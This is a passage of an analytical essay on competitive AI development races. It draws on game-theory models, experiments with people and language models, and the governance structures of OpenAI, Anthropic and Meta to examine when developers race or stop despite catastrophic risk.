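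The same arithmetic applies to agreements to slow down. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse works in reverse when any one party can block a joint plan, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. Suppose five developers must all sign an agreement to pause, and the pause would benefit each of them by one standard deviation of the error in their estimates. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the pause harmful, so there is a 58% chance that at least one refuses.

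Armstrong doubts that the unilateralist's curse causes much harm in ordinary life. In his *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he gives the example of a chemist whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The chemist should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems. Most new businesses fail, yet society gains when optimists keep starting them. He thinks the curse matters most where no later check exists, which is likely with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. He thinks all three apply to future AI.

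Armstrong also argues that estimates differ more for rare disasters, because data are scarce and each forecaster relies on a theory. Published estimates for AI range from the survey medians of 5% to 10% that Gan cites to the AI Futures Project's 75%, though only the 75% estimate assumes a race at full speed. Even so, the firm worth 100 should take its step if the risk is 10% and refuse if it is 75%, so a developer's choice may depend on whose forecasts it believes.

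### Copying the winner

A developer that settles for a workable rule, as Simon thought people do, may never estimate the risk at all, rightly or wrongly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such developers with evolutionary game theory, which biologists first used to study how behaviour spreads among animals.

Each developer in the model has one of three habits. It always works safely, always works unsafely, or starts safely and then copies its rival's last move. A developer sometimes compares its earnings with another's and tends to adopt the other's habit if it pays better. Occasionally, a developer tries a habit at random. Unsafe work saves money and multiplies a developer's speed by s, but a developer that always works unsafely has a chance p of a setback that wipes out its own earnings.

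When the final prize is large and close, developers' earnings depend almost entirely on who wins it. Suppose an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one (s = 1.5) but has a 70% chance of losing its winnings (p = 70%). Earnings here are per round, as a fraction of what the prize is worth per round to a safe winner. Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer with a safe rival wins the whole prize but gets only 0.45 on average (1.5 × 0.3), because it keeps its winnings only 30% of the time.

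| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Unsafe developer | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.34 |

A rational developer that expects its rival to be safe will be safe too, because it then earns 0.5 instead of 0.45. Two rational developers may therefore both choose safety, though they may also both be unsafe. Other developers copy whoever earns more, without forming expectations about their rivals. If half of them start out unsafe, the unsafe ones earn more on average, so the rest copy them until everyone is unsafe and earns 0.225 instead of 0.5.

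Han and colleagues derive two boundaries from payoffs like these. Everyone is better off if all are safe when

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{s}$$

but copying favours safety only when

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

At a speed of 1.5, these boundaries are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers who imitate others drift towards unsafe work that leaves them all worse off. With the same payoffs, mutual safety becomes an equilibrium for rational developers once the risk reaches 67%. The two theories' predictions therefore differ when the risk is between 67% and 78%, where rational developers might work safely but imitators would not.

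When the prize is a long way off, earnings along the way matter more than winning, and safe habits spread. Han and colleagues find that developers keep copying each other's caution even when setbacks are so unlikely that everyone would earn more by taking risks.

A convincing new estimate of the hazard would slow a rational developer but have no effect on an imitator, which looks only at what its rivals earn. A tax on unsafe work could affect both. Real imitators may also be more reckless than imitators in the model, which compare average earnings with setbacks included. If an unsafe rival has been lucky so far, a developer sees it earning 1.5, not 0.45, and may copy it even when the risk is above 78%.

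It also matters whom developers compete with and copy. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modelled the race on networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. When every developer had the same small number of neighbours, the results barely changed. When a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe work became much rarer across most of the conditions they tried. They suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry through a small number of well-connected firms.

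### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant ran a company and competed with one other person for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

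In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. If both chose safe development, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

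The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner chose the unsafe option, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows expected earnings for a race of average length, and how often people chose the unsafe option from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against an always safe rival | Unsafe choices made |
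|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

Two players who were always unsafe at a maximum risk of 90% would expect to earn about an eighth of what two safe players would. Yet people chose the unsafe option as often at 90% as at 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han had announced this comparison before collecting data and expected people to be safer at 90%. They also expected people's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't.

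The screen showed each player's accumulated risk in every round, so ignorance of the danger cannot explain why people barely adjusted to it. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for equilibria among four simple strategies. At risk levels of 10% and 60%, every equilibrium strategy they found begins with an unsafe move. At 90%, the only equilibrium strategy was to begin safely and then copy the rival. Rational players limited to these strategies should have changed their behaviour sharply between 60% and 90%.

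Even the small difference between the 10% group and the others may not be due to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. Once they allowed for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was not statistically significant.

After the researchers found nothing in their planned comparisons, they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people reacted to their rivals. In one analysis, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.3, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. People whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

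The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis ignored first-round choices. When a player had just chosen unsafely and the rival safely, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han call these findings exploratory and warn that they don't establish cause and effect.

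A rational firm may also race because its rival does, so matching an unsafe rival is not necessarily a mistake. The players' weak response to a ninefold change in risk is harder to reconcile with rational play. But in the game only a winner can suffer the setback, so a player who falls behind is safe. In a real race, a disaster caused by the leader could also kill a developer that had fallen behind.

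### Language models in the same race

Researchers sometimes use language models as cheap stand-ins for human participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the game from the original experiment and compared them with the people who had played it. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafely 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

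A model can be close to the human average and still behave differently from people. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that average, but its choices had little to do with its rival's previous move, which was the best predictor of what people did. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did, acting unsafely in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into eleven common patterns and found human players in every one, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

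Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk, rather than avoided it, also raised its share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. People's measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to how unsafely they played.

Some of the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in only one model, a small one that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. They describe all their results as exploratory. A forecaster who used language models to predict how developers behave could get almost any answer, depending on the model and the instructions.

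### Whether stakes and expertise help

Defenders of the rational-developer assumption can reply that none of this applies to real developers. The participants in the race were members of the public who could earn a bonus of at most £5. A company risking billions will hire experts and think much harder.

The studies of chief executives partly answer this objection, though the experiment cannot. Those executives had long experience and were risking large sums of their own money, yet between 20% and 40% met Malmendier and Tate's test for overconfidence. Most did not, which supports the defenders. But if five developers drew their chief executives at random from such a group, the chance that at least one was overconfident would be 67% if the true rate were 20%, and 92% if it were 40%.

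Expertise should make estimates more accurate. If it halved the errors in the example of the five firms, from 5 percentage points to 2.5, the chance that at least one took the harmful step would fall from 58% to 11%. But if the experts also shared a bias, underestimating the risk by 2.5 points on average, the chance would return to 58%.

Experts may share a bias if they like the work they are assessing. Armstrong describes researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When criticised, they relied on internal reviews, on reviewers with similar priorities and on general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. These methods had worked for ordinary research but were not designed for a small chance of a very large disaster.

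How much a firm will spend investigating a risk depends on what the firm itself stands to gain or lose. The firm that thought its risk was either 2% or 30% would pay about 6 to learn which. Society gains 25 if the step succeeds and loses 10,000 in a catastrophe, so the same information would be worth about 1,490 to society if it stopped the firm in the 30% case. A firm could therefore rationally spend only 6 on the question and still get the wrong answer.

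A public body could do the research and publish it. The firm would then refuse the step if the risk was 30%, but would still go ahead if it was 2%, with an expected loss to society of about 175.

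## Developers that want something other than profit

A developer can know exactly how large the hazard is and still not maximise profit, because it wants something else. Several of the organisations closest to building advanced AI claim to have other goals. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Its rival Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, chief executive Dario Amodei that day recalled the founders' belief that the technology "should be built for the benefit of humankind".

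Such statements are easy to make, but some of the founders' other choices would be expensive. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and would keep about $4 billion. People who mainly wanted to be rich would probably not make that pledge. The founders might still want the highest possible share price, because it would mean more money for the causes they support.

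### What else a developer might want

A developer that wants to spread the benefits of a technology has a reason to hurry. Amodei has spoken of losing his father to a disease that later became curable. Suppose a technology would save a million lives a year, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. A developer that counted only the lives of people now alive would accept a year's delay if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Gan's laboratories, even when maximising their joint earnings, would accept the same delay only if it lowered that chance by about 3 percentage points. The wish to do good gives a developer some reason to hurry, but much less than the profit motive does.

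Scientists may want to make a discovery, or to be known for making it. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, was worried about how governments would use the technology. He said he continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", The New Yorker reported. A tax on profits would do little to discourage a scientist motivated by discovery, who may also want to publish for the credit.

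Few people admit to wanting power, so most evidence of that motive comes from their colleagues and rivals. In 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk, their fellow co-founder of OpenAI, that the company structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control" over the technology. They acknowledged that he had denied wanting it. Political leaders are more open about seeking national advantage. Vladimir Putin told Russian students that year that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

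People who want power or national advantage see little benefit in a rival's success, even if it is safe. They have a high "enmity", in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, and will give up more safety to win. Askell and colleagues argue that motives other than profit "will rarely push against" responsible development, which is why they treat the profit-maximising company as a worst case. This is plausible for kindness and concern about harm, but much less so for power, prestige and patriotism. Even concern about harm can make a developer less careful.

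### Racing to keep the technology in safer hands

Suppose a laboratory cares only about preventing a catastrophe. It estimates that its own system would carry a 10% risk and its rival's a 30% risk, and that each has an even chance of finishing first, so the overall risk is 20%. If it raced, its system's risk would rise to 15%, but its chance of finishing first would rise to 70%. The overall risk would fall to 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 30%, or 19.5%, so it races.

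Now suppose the rival reasons the same way about the first laboratory. If both race, each adds 5 points to its own risk, and each one's chance of finishing first returns to 50%. The table shows the first laboratory's estimate of the overall risk.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory is careful | 20% | 27.5% |
| Laboratory races | 19.5% | 25% |

Racing looks safer to the laboratory whatever its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Both therefore race and expect a 25% risk, when the risk would have been 20% if both had been careful. Neither has improved its chance of finishing first. They are in the same position as two profit-seeking firms, although neither laboratory wants money.

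To see what the argument depends on, let q be the laboratory's chance of finishing first, a its own risk and b its rival's, with a dash marking the values if it races. Racing against a careful rival lowers the overall risk when

$$(q'-q)(b-a') > q(a'-a)$$

The left side is the benefit of taking first place from a more dangerous rival, and the right side is the extra danger in the cases where the laboratory would have won anyway. In the example these are 3 and 2.5 percentage points, so the laboratory has only a slight reason to race. If it put its rival's risk at 25% instead of 30%, it would stay careful as long as the rival did. If it put the risk below 17.5%, it would stay careful even if the rival raced. If two laboratories each put the other's risk between 17.5% and 27.5%, and their beliefs were otherwise the same as in the example, they could both race or both be careful, depending on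 what each expected of the other.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, restraint is easier when firms count society's losses, and there are fewer conditions under which both firms always race. The danger in this model is the same whichever firm leads, so a firm that fears a catastrophe can't make the world safer by taking the lead.

The example of a developer that wants both to win and to avoid catastrophe shows how much this difference matters. Suppose the developer values finishing first without a catastrophe at 1 and any catastrophe at −L. The other numbers are as before, and its rival is careful. The table shows how much the developer gains by racing, depending on how dangerous it thinks the rival is.

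| Cost of a catastrophe (L) | Rival's risk is 10%, like its own | Rival's risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 5 | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| 50 | −1.61 | 0.40 |

A developer that considers its rival as safe as itself stops racing once L exceeds about 4, but one that considers its rival three times as dangerous becomes more eager to race as L rises. So whether concern about catastrophe slows a developer depends on whether it believes the danger would be much greater if a rival led.

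Two laboratories cannot both be right that the other is three times as dangerous. If each allowed for this and put both risks at 20%, a laboratory that raced while the other held back would raise the overall risk from 20% to 23.5%, so both would hold back. But one of them may be safer, and ignoring good evidence of that would be foolish. Even then, racing helps only if the rival does not respond. If the rival raced too, the safer laboratory would face a 25% risk instead of 20%, even if its estimates were accurate.

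OpenAI's founders anticipated part of this problem. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, as long as that project shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. A laboratory that thinks its rival is three times as dangerous as itself would probably decide that the rival doesn't qualify.

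Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as driven by profit can be self-fulfilling, and the example suggests one way this could happen. A laboratory that assumes its rival cares only about money may estimate the rival's risk at 30% when it is actually 10%. The laboratory then races, and the rival takes this as proof that the laboratory was driven by profit all along.

### Disagreement inside the company

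So far this section has treated each laboratory as having a single aim. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition of people who want different things and never fully settle their differences. Managers, workers and investors bargain over targets, such as sales or market share, and the company tries to meet these without maximising any of them. When the targets conflict, it often deals with them one at a time. In good years, it also has what they called slack, which is money beyond what it needs to keep everybody from leaving.

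A laboratory with plenty of money and computing power can have both a large safety team and a fast launch, so its leaders may never have to decide which matters more. We don't learn which they would sacrifice until either resource runs short.

A company of rational people may not have consistent preferences. Suppose three equally powerful groups in a laboratory are deciding whether to launch a system now, launch it after six months of safety work, or cancel it.

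| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Launch now | Launch later | Cancel |
| Safety staff | Launch later | Cancel | Launch now |
| Researchers who want the computers for the next system | Cancel | Launch now | Launch later |

Two of the three groups prefer launching now to launching later, two prefer launching later to cancelling, and two prefer cancelling to launching now. Whichever option the company picks, a majority would prefer another. The result depends on the order of the votes, so a forecaster who knew exactly what each group wanted would also need to know who decides that order.

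Staff with rare skills have power beyond what a company's rules give them, because a competitor would hire them immediately and they could also start one themselves. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. When safety-minded people leave a laboratory this way, those who remain may be less cautious on average, and the race gains another competitor.

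### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and from 2019 raised money through a subsidiary that capped its investors' returns. In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general also secured a commitment that the directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security.

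On paper, the Foundation can therefore overrule both investors and executives. But when the new structure began, almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so using this power would mostly have meant reversing their own decisions. The Foundation exists to restrain the pursuit of profit, but it also has a large financial interest in profit, because its shares were worth about $130 billion at the time and it can do more good with them if the company prospers.

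The non-profit's directors had already used their strongest power once, when they dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. They took him back five days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. The board's legal right to remove him was never in doubt, but it gave way because it would otherwise have been left in charge of a company with hardly any employees.

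Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. This status protects directors who give up profit for the public purpose, but rarely forces them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for failing to balance the different interests, so members of the public who might suffer in a catastrophe cannot.

Anthropic's main additional safeguard, described in its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, is a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, sets out the present arrangement. As Lichtenberg explains, a single Class T share lets the Trust elect a majority of the board. A single Class F share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else. If most of the founders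 cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders, and the share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days.

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Trust has no say in daily management or strategy. If it wanted a different chief executive, it would have to choose directors willing to replace him. In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now formed a majority.

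The Trust soon gave up that majority by not filling a seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's four appointees resigned in May and that his seat was still empty in early October. The board then had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break most ties.

Shareholders may also be able to overrule the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the share sale, argued that they apparently could, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything they disliked. loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation, and concluded that any way of dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders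 can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. If he is right, the Trust could probably stop a founder who had lost the support of colleagues and staff, but not founders and staff who agreed with each other.

We can't judge from a list of appointments whether the Trust would restrain the company. The hard test would be a launch that the founders, staff and investors all wanted but the trustees thought too dangerous. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October its four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. People with those backgrounds may be excellent at choosing directors, but they would probably depend on the company's staff to tell them how dangerous a new system was.

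Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, has the final say at the company, which also develops advanced AI. He holds most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, although he owns a much smaller part of the company. He can decide who sits on the board, and the other shareholders together cannot outvote him. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and have lost each time.

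Zuckerberg's control has allowed Meta to spend tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite investors' complaints, which a company under ordinary shareholder pressure might not have done. It has also helped Meta resist pressure about safety. The Straits Times reports that Meta spent years opposing shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Founder control lets a company pursue an aim other than profit, but whether that makes the company safer depends on the founder.

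### Whether competition turns every mission into profit-seeking

Defenders of the profit assumption can accept that founders have other aims but argue that these hardly matter. A laboratory cannot influence how the world develops AI unless it stays near the front, which requires enormous amounts of money. It must therefore do whatever a profit-seeking rival would do, or lose its customers, investors and staff to that rival. This reasoning resembles the earlier argument about market selection, which concerned firms that misjudge what is profitable.

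Anthropic's finances support this reply. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its commitments to buy or lease computing power and other infrastructure at about $895 billion, with $70 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, and at that rate of $68 billion a year, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. The company therefore almost certainly needs to keep growing quickly to pay for them. The founders' power to outvote shareholders does not release the company from what it owes suppliers.

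Such commitments can make a developer accept more risk. Suppose the firm worth 100 has signed contracts that would reduce its value to 40 if it delayed its step, but it would still be worth 125 if it went ahead and succeeded. It would then accept a risk of up to 68% instead of 20%. A firm devoted to preventing catastrophe could make a similar calculation, because it would lose most of its influence over safety if it went bankrupt.

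Anthropic could probably afford a delay of several months, though not of many years. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised more than $100 billion from the share sale and a private placement.

The reply also confuses needing to earn enough money with needing to earn as much as possible. Suppose a laboratory must earn 70 to pay its bills and can choose between two plans. One earns 100 with a 2% risk of catastrophe, and the other earns 80 with a 0.5% risk. A profit-maximiser chooses the first, which is worth 98 on average compared with 79.6 for the second. A laboratory that gives enough weight to preventing catastrophe chooses the second and still pays its bills. If competition raised the minimum to 90, only the first plan would earn enough, and both laboratories would choose it. A mission therefore has most influence when a developer is rich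 or well ahead, and least in a close and expensive race.

On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, and not to bend to business pressure. But Mowshowitz takes the company's October filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would hold back a particular system it considered unsafe but would not slow its overall progress while others continued. Holding back such a system would still depart from profit-seeking, but much less than the promise suggests.

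The reply is partly right, because competition can make a developer with a mission race as hard as one that wants money. The belief that the technology is safer in its own hands can do the same without financial pressure. An observer could not tell a laboratory's motive from the fact that it was racing, but laboratories with different motives would respond to different policies. A large enough tax on speed would slow the profit-seeker, while evidence that its rival was careful would not. The laboratory that raced because it put its rival's risk at 30% would stop if an auditor it trusted showed that the true figure was 15%.

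## Developers that doubt their rivals' rationality

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. A developer in this position may know the hazard, care only about profit and still race because it doubts that its rivals would stop if it did.

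*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from the technology it has built, but earns less as its rival moves further ahead. The danger depends on the leader's technology and ends only when both firms have stopped.

### When firms see each other stop

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that it is common knowledge that both are rational. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the technology then advances at least to a floor and no further than a ceiling. The floor is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The ceiling is where a firm level with its rival would no longer gain from going further, even if the rival stopped.

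In one of the paper's examples, more advanced technology earns a firm more money and a larger share of the market. When the firms are level, further development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 per unit, partly because it takes customers from its rival. A firm far ahead has fewer customers left to take, so it gains less from further development. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of development. The floor is at about 1.9 units and the ceiling at about 3.5, where the hazard rate reaches 0.8. The chance of a catastrophe along the way is about 44% for firms that stop at the floor and 78% for firms that stop at the ceiling. Rational firms with perfect information do stop, but they may stop very late, since in one equilibrium both go all the way to the ceiling.

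The argument for the ceiling works backwards from the last firm still developing. Past the ceiling, the hazard outweighs anything this firm could gain, so it stops immediately. When both firms have reached the ceiling, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too, which ends the danger. Carrying on would be worse for it than stopping, even in the best case, where its rival stands still, so neither firm goes further.

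With two firms, each needs to know only that its rival would act rationally once it was alone. The same reasoning covers any number of firms, but they need to know more about each other as the number grows. With three, the first to stop must believe that the other two are rational and that they know this about each other. Common knowledge of rationality guarantees all the beliefs required, however many firms there are.

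### When the news arrives late

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study a delay before a firm learns that its rival has sped up. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firm learns late that its rival has stopped. If a firm stops first, its profit shrinks and the danger continues until its rival finds out.

The main example in *Racing to Ruin* uses the same profit formula as that paper, with α = 0.5 for a firm's own progress and β = 0.25 for its rival's. The discount rate r is 0.1, and the hazard rate λ is 1 while either firm is developing. News of a stop arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. If r corresponds to 5% a year, one unit of time is two years and the hazard rate is 50% a year.

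Since the hazard of 1 exceeds the profit growth of 0.5, the ceiling is at zero. Two rational firms with instant news would therefore stop at once, and each would be worth 1/r, or 10 times its current profit. The other possibilities are worth

$$V_{\text{race}}=\frac{1}{r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta},\qquad V_{\text{alone}}=\frac{1}{r+\lambda+\beta}$$

$$V_{\text{first}}=V_{\text{alone}}+\frac{\omega\,(1/r-V_{\text{alone}})}{\omega+r+\lambda+\beta}$$

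If both firms race forever, each is worth 1.18. A firm that stops while its rival never does is worth 0.74. If the rival is rational and will stop once it learns that the first firm has stopped, the first firm is worth between 0.74 and 10, depending on how quickly the rival finds out. At a detection rate of 0.5, which means an average delay of two units of time, it is worth 3.24.

Racing for ever is an equilibrium if stopping first is worth less than 1.18, which happens when the average delay is longer than 15 units. The race would cause a catastrophe after one unit on average, so with a delay of 15 the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving in time. Stopping first is still as good as racing at that delay, because a mutual stop is worth so much more than a race. Delay alone therefore does little harm in this example, since stopping together remains an equilibrium even when the delay is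 long enough to make an endless race one too.

Shorter delays instead tempt each firm to keep racing in the hope that the other will stop first. A firm whose rival has just stopped is worth 5.45 if it races until it hears the news, compared with 3.24 for the firm that stops first. Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose by holding out but whoever gives in first loses more.

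Fast news keeps such a contest short. If the average delay were a hundredth of a unit, a developer would gain only 0.07 by outlasting its rival but lose 7.5 for each unit of time the two spent racing. It would therefore have no reason to hold out for much longer than a hundredth of a unit. Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this result. If the hazard and the loss from a rival's progress stay within certain limits and news is fast enough, developers stop in every equilibrium, and the average distance they go past the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

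### When the rival may never stop

The analysis so far has assumed that each firm knows its rival would stop on hearing the news. Fudenberg and Koh relax this assumption with an idea from Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), which studies a firm facing a series of challengers. If the challengers think there is a small chance that the firm always fights, even at a loss, a rational firm may fight too, to scare off later challengers.

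In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm is rational with probability p and is otherwise a "crazy type" that never stops racing. A reputation for craziness does not help a firm, because a rival that is sure the firm will never stop is worth 1.18 if it races and 0.74 if it stops, so it races too.

The table shows what a firm is worth at a detection rate of 0.5.

| What the firm does | Rival is rational | Rival never stops |
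|---|---|---|
| Stops at the same moment as a rational rival would | 10 | 0.74 |
| Races until it has proof that its rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stops first, while even a rational rival races until it hears | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Races for ever, as a rational rival also does | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Suppose the firm expects a rational rival to stop now. If the firm also stops now instead of waiting for proof, it gains 4.55 with a rational rival and loses 0.44 with a crazy one. It should stop if 4.55p is at least 0.44(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rival is rational. This requires p to be at least 8.7%.

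Now suppose the firm expects even a rational rival to race until that rival hears some news. By stopping first, the firm gains 2.07 if the rival is rational and again loses 0.44 if not. Stopping first is worthwhile only if p, the probability that the rival is rational, is at least 17.4%.

When p is below 8.7%, every equilibrium is a race that continues until the catastrophe. Doubt can therefore do something that delay alone cannot, which is to rule out stopping altogether. When p is between 8.7% and 17.4%, two rational firms may both stop at once or both race for ever, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 17.4%, they can no longer be certain to race for ever, and the probability that they do is at most

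$$\left(\frac{0.211}{p/(1-p)}\right)^2$$

Odds of 0.211 correspond to a probability of 17.4%. The upper limit falls from 71% when p is 20% to 4% when p is 50% and 0.05% when p is 90%.

A firm that never stops makes the catastrophe certain whatever its rival does. If only one firm in ten is rational, both firms are rational in just 1% of pairs, so the other 99% end in catastrophe even if rational firms always stop. The thresholds matter most when firms doubt each other more than they should. Two rational firms that each put the probability that the other is rational at 5% would race and make the catastrophe certain, although both would much rather stop together.

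The thresholds are low because the hazard is so high that two rational firms would stop at once. A firm that stops alone gives up only 0.44, since it would probably not have survived the race for long anyway. Changing the hazard or the discount rate, and leaving everything else as it was, gives different results:

| Hazard | Discount rate | Every equilibrium races if p is below | An endless race is no longer certain in any equilibrium if p is above |
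|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 26% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 38% | 38% |

Impatient firms need more confidence in each other, because they care less about the long, safe future that a mutual stop would bring. Firms facing a smaller hazard have more to lose by stopping alone. If the hazard were below 0.5, they would race even if each was certain that the other was rational. (The example's original values break a condition that the paper states, that r should exceed α − β, but the thresholds don't depend on it.)

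### How faster news can prevent a stop

To see whether faster news makes stopping easier, suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 10%, and the hazard and discount rate return to their original values. The table shows a firm's expected value for three different delays in the news. The columns for stopping together and waiting for proof assume that a rational rival stops now, and the other two assume that it races until it hears news.

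| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.87 | 1.29 | 1.18 |

At a delay of 2, stopping together is slightly better than waiting for proof, so rational firms can tacitly agree to stop. Halving the delay makes waiting less dangerous, because a firm spends less time racing after its rival has stopped, and the firm now does better to wait for proof. But its rational rival reaches the same conclusion, so neither stops and neither gets proof. Stopping first is still worse than racing, and in every equilibrium the firms race forever.

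Halving the delay again makes stopping first better than racing, because a rational rival will learn of the stop sooner. An endless race between two rational firms is then no longer certain, though its probability may still be as high as 59%. If p were below 4.7%, every equilibrium would be a race even with no delay.

Firms with more confidence in each other don't face this problem. If p is 50%, shortening the delay from 2 to 1 to 0.5 reduces the upper limit on the chance of an endless race from 4.4% to 1.5% to 0.7%. Faster news is harmful only when firms have so little confidence in each other that neither will go first.

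### Which doubts count as craziness

The July 2026 version of *Racing to Ruin* calls p "trust", while the August revision calls it "perceived rationality". Neither name quite fits. A "crazy" rival is any rival that would keep going even after learning that it was the only firm still developing, and such a rival need not be irrational or untrustworthy.

A rival that misjudges the risk can behave this way. In the example, a profit-seeking firm stops when it is alone because the hazard of 1 exceeds its profit growth of 0.5. If it thought the hazard was 0.4, it would carry on and look to its rival exactly like a firm that never stops.

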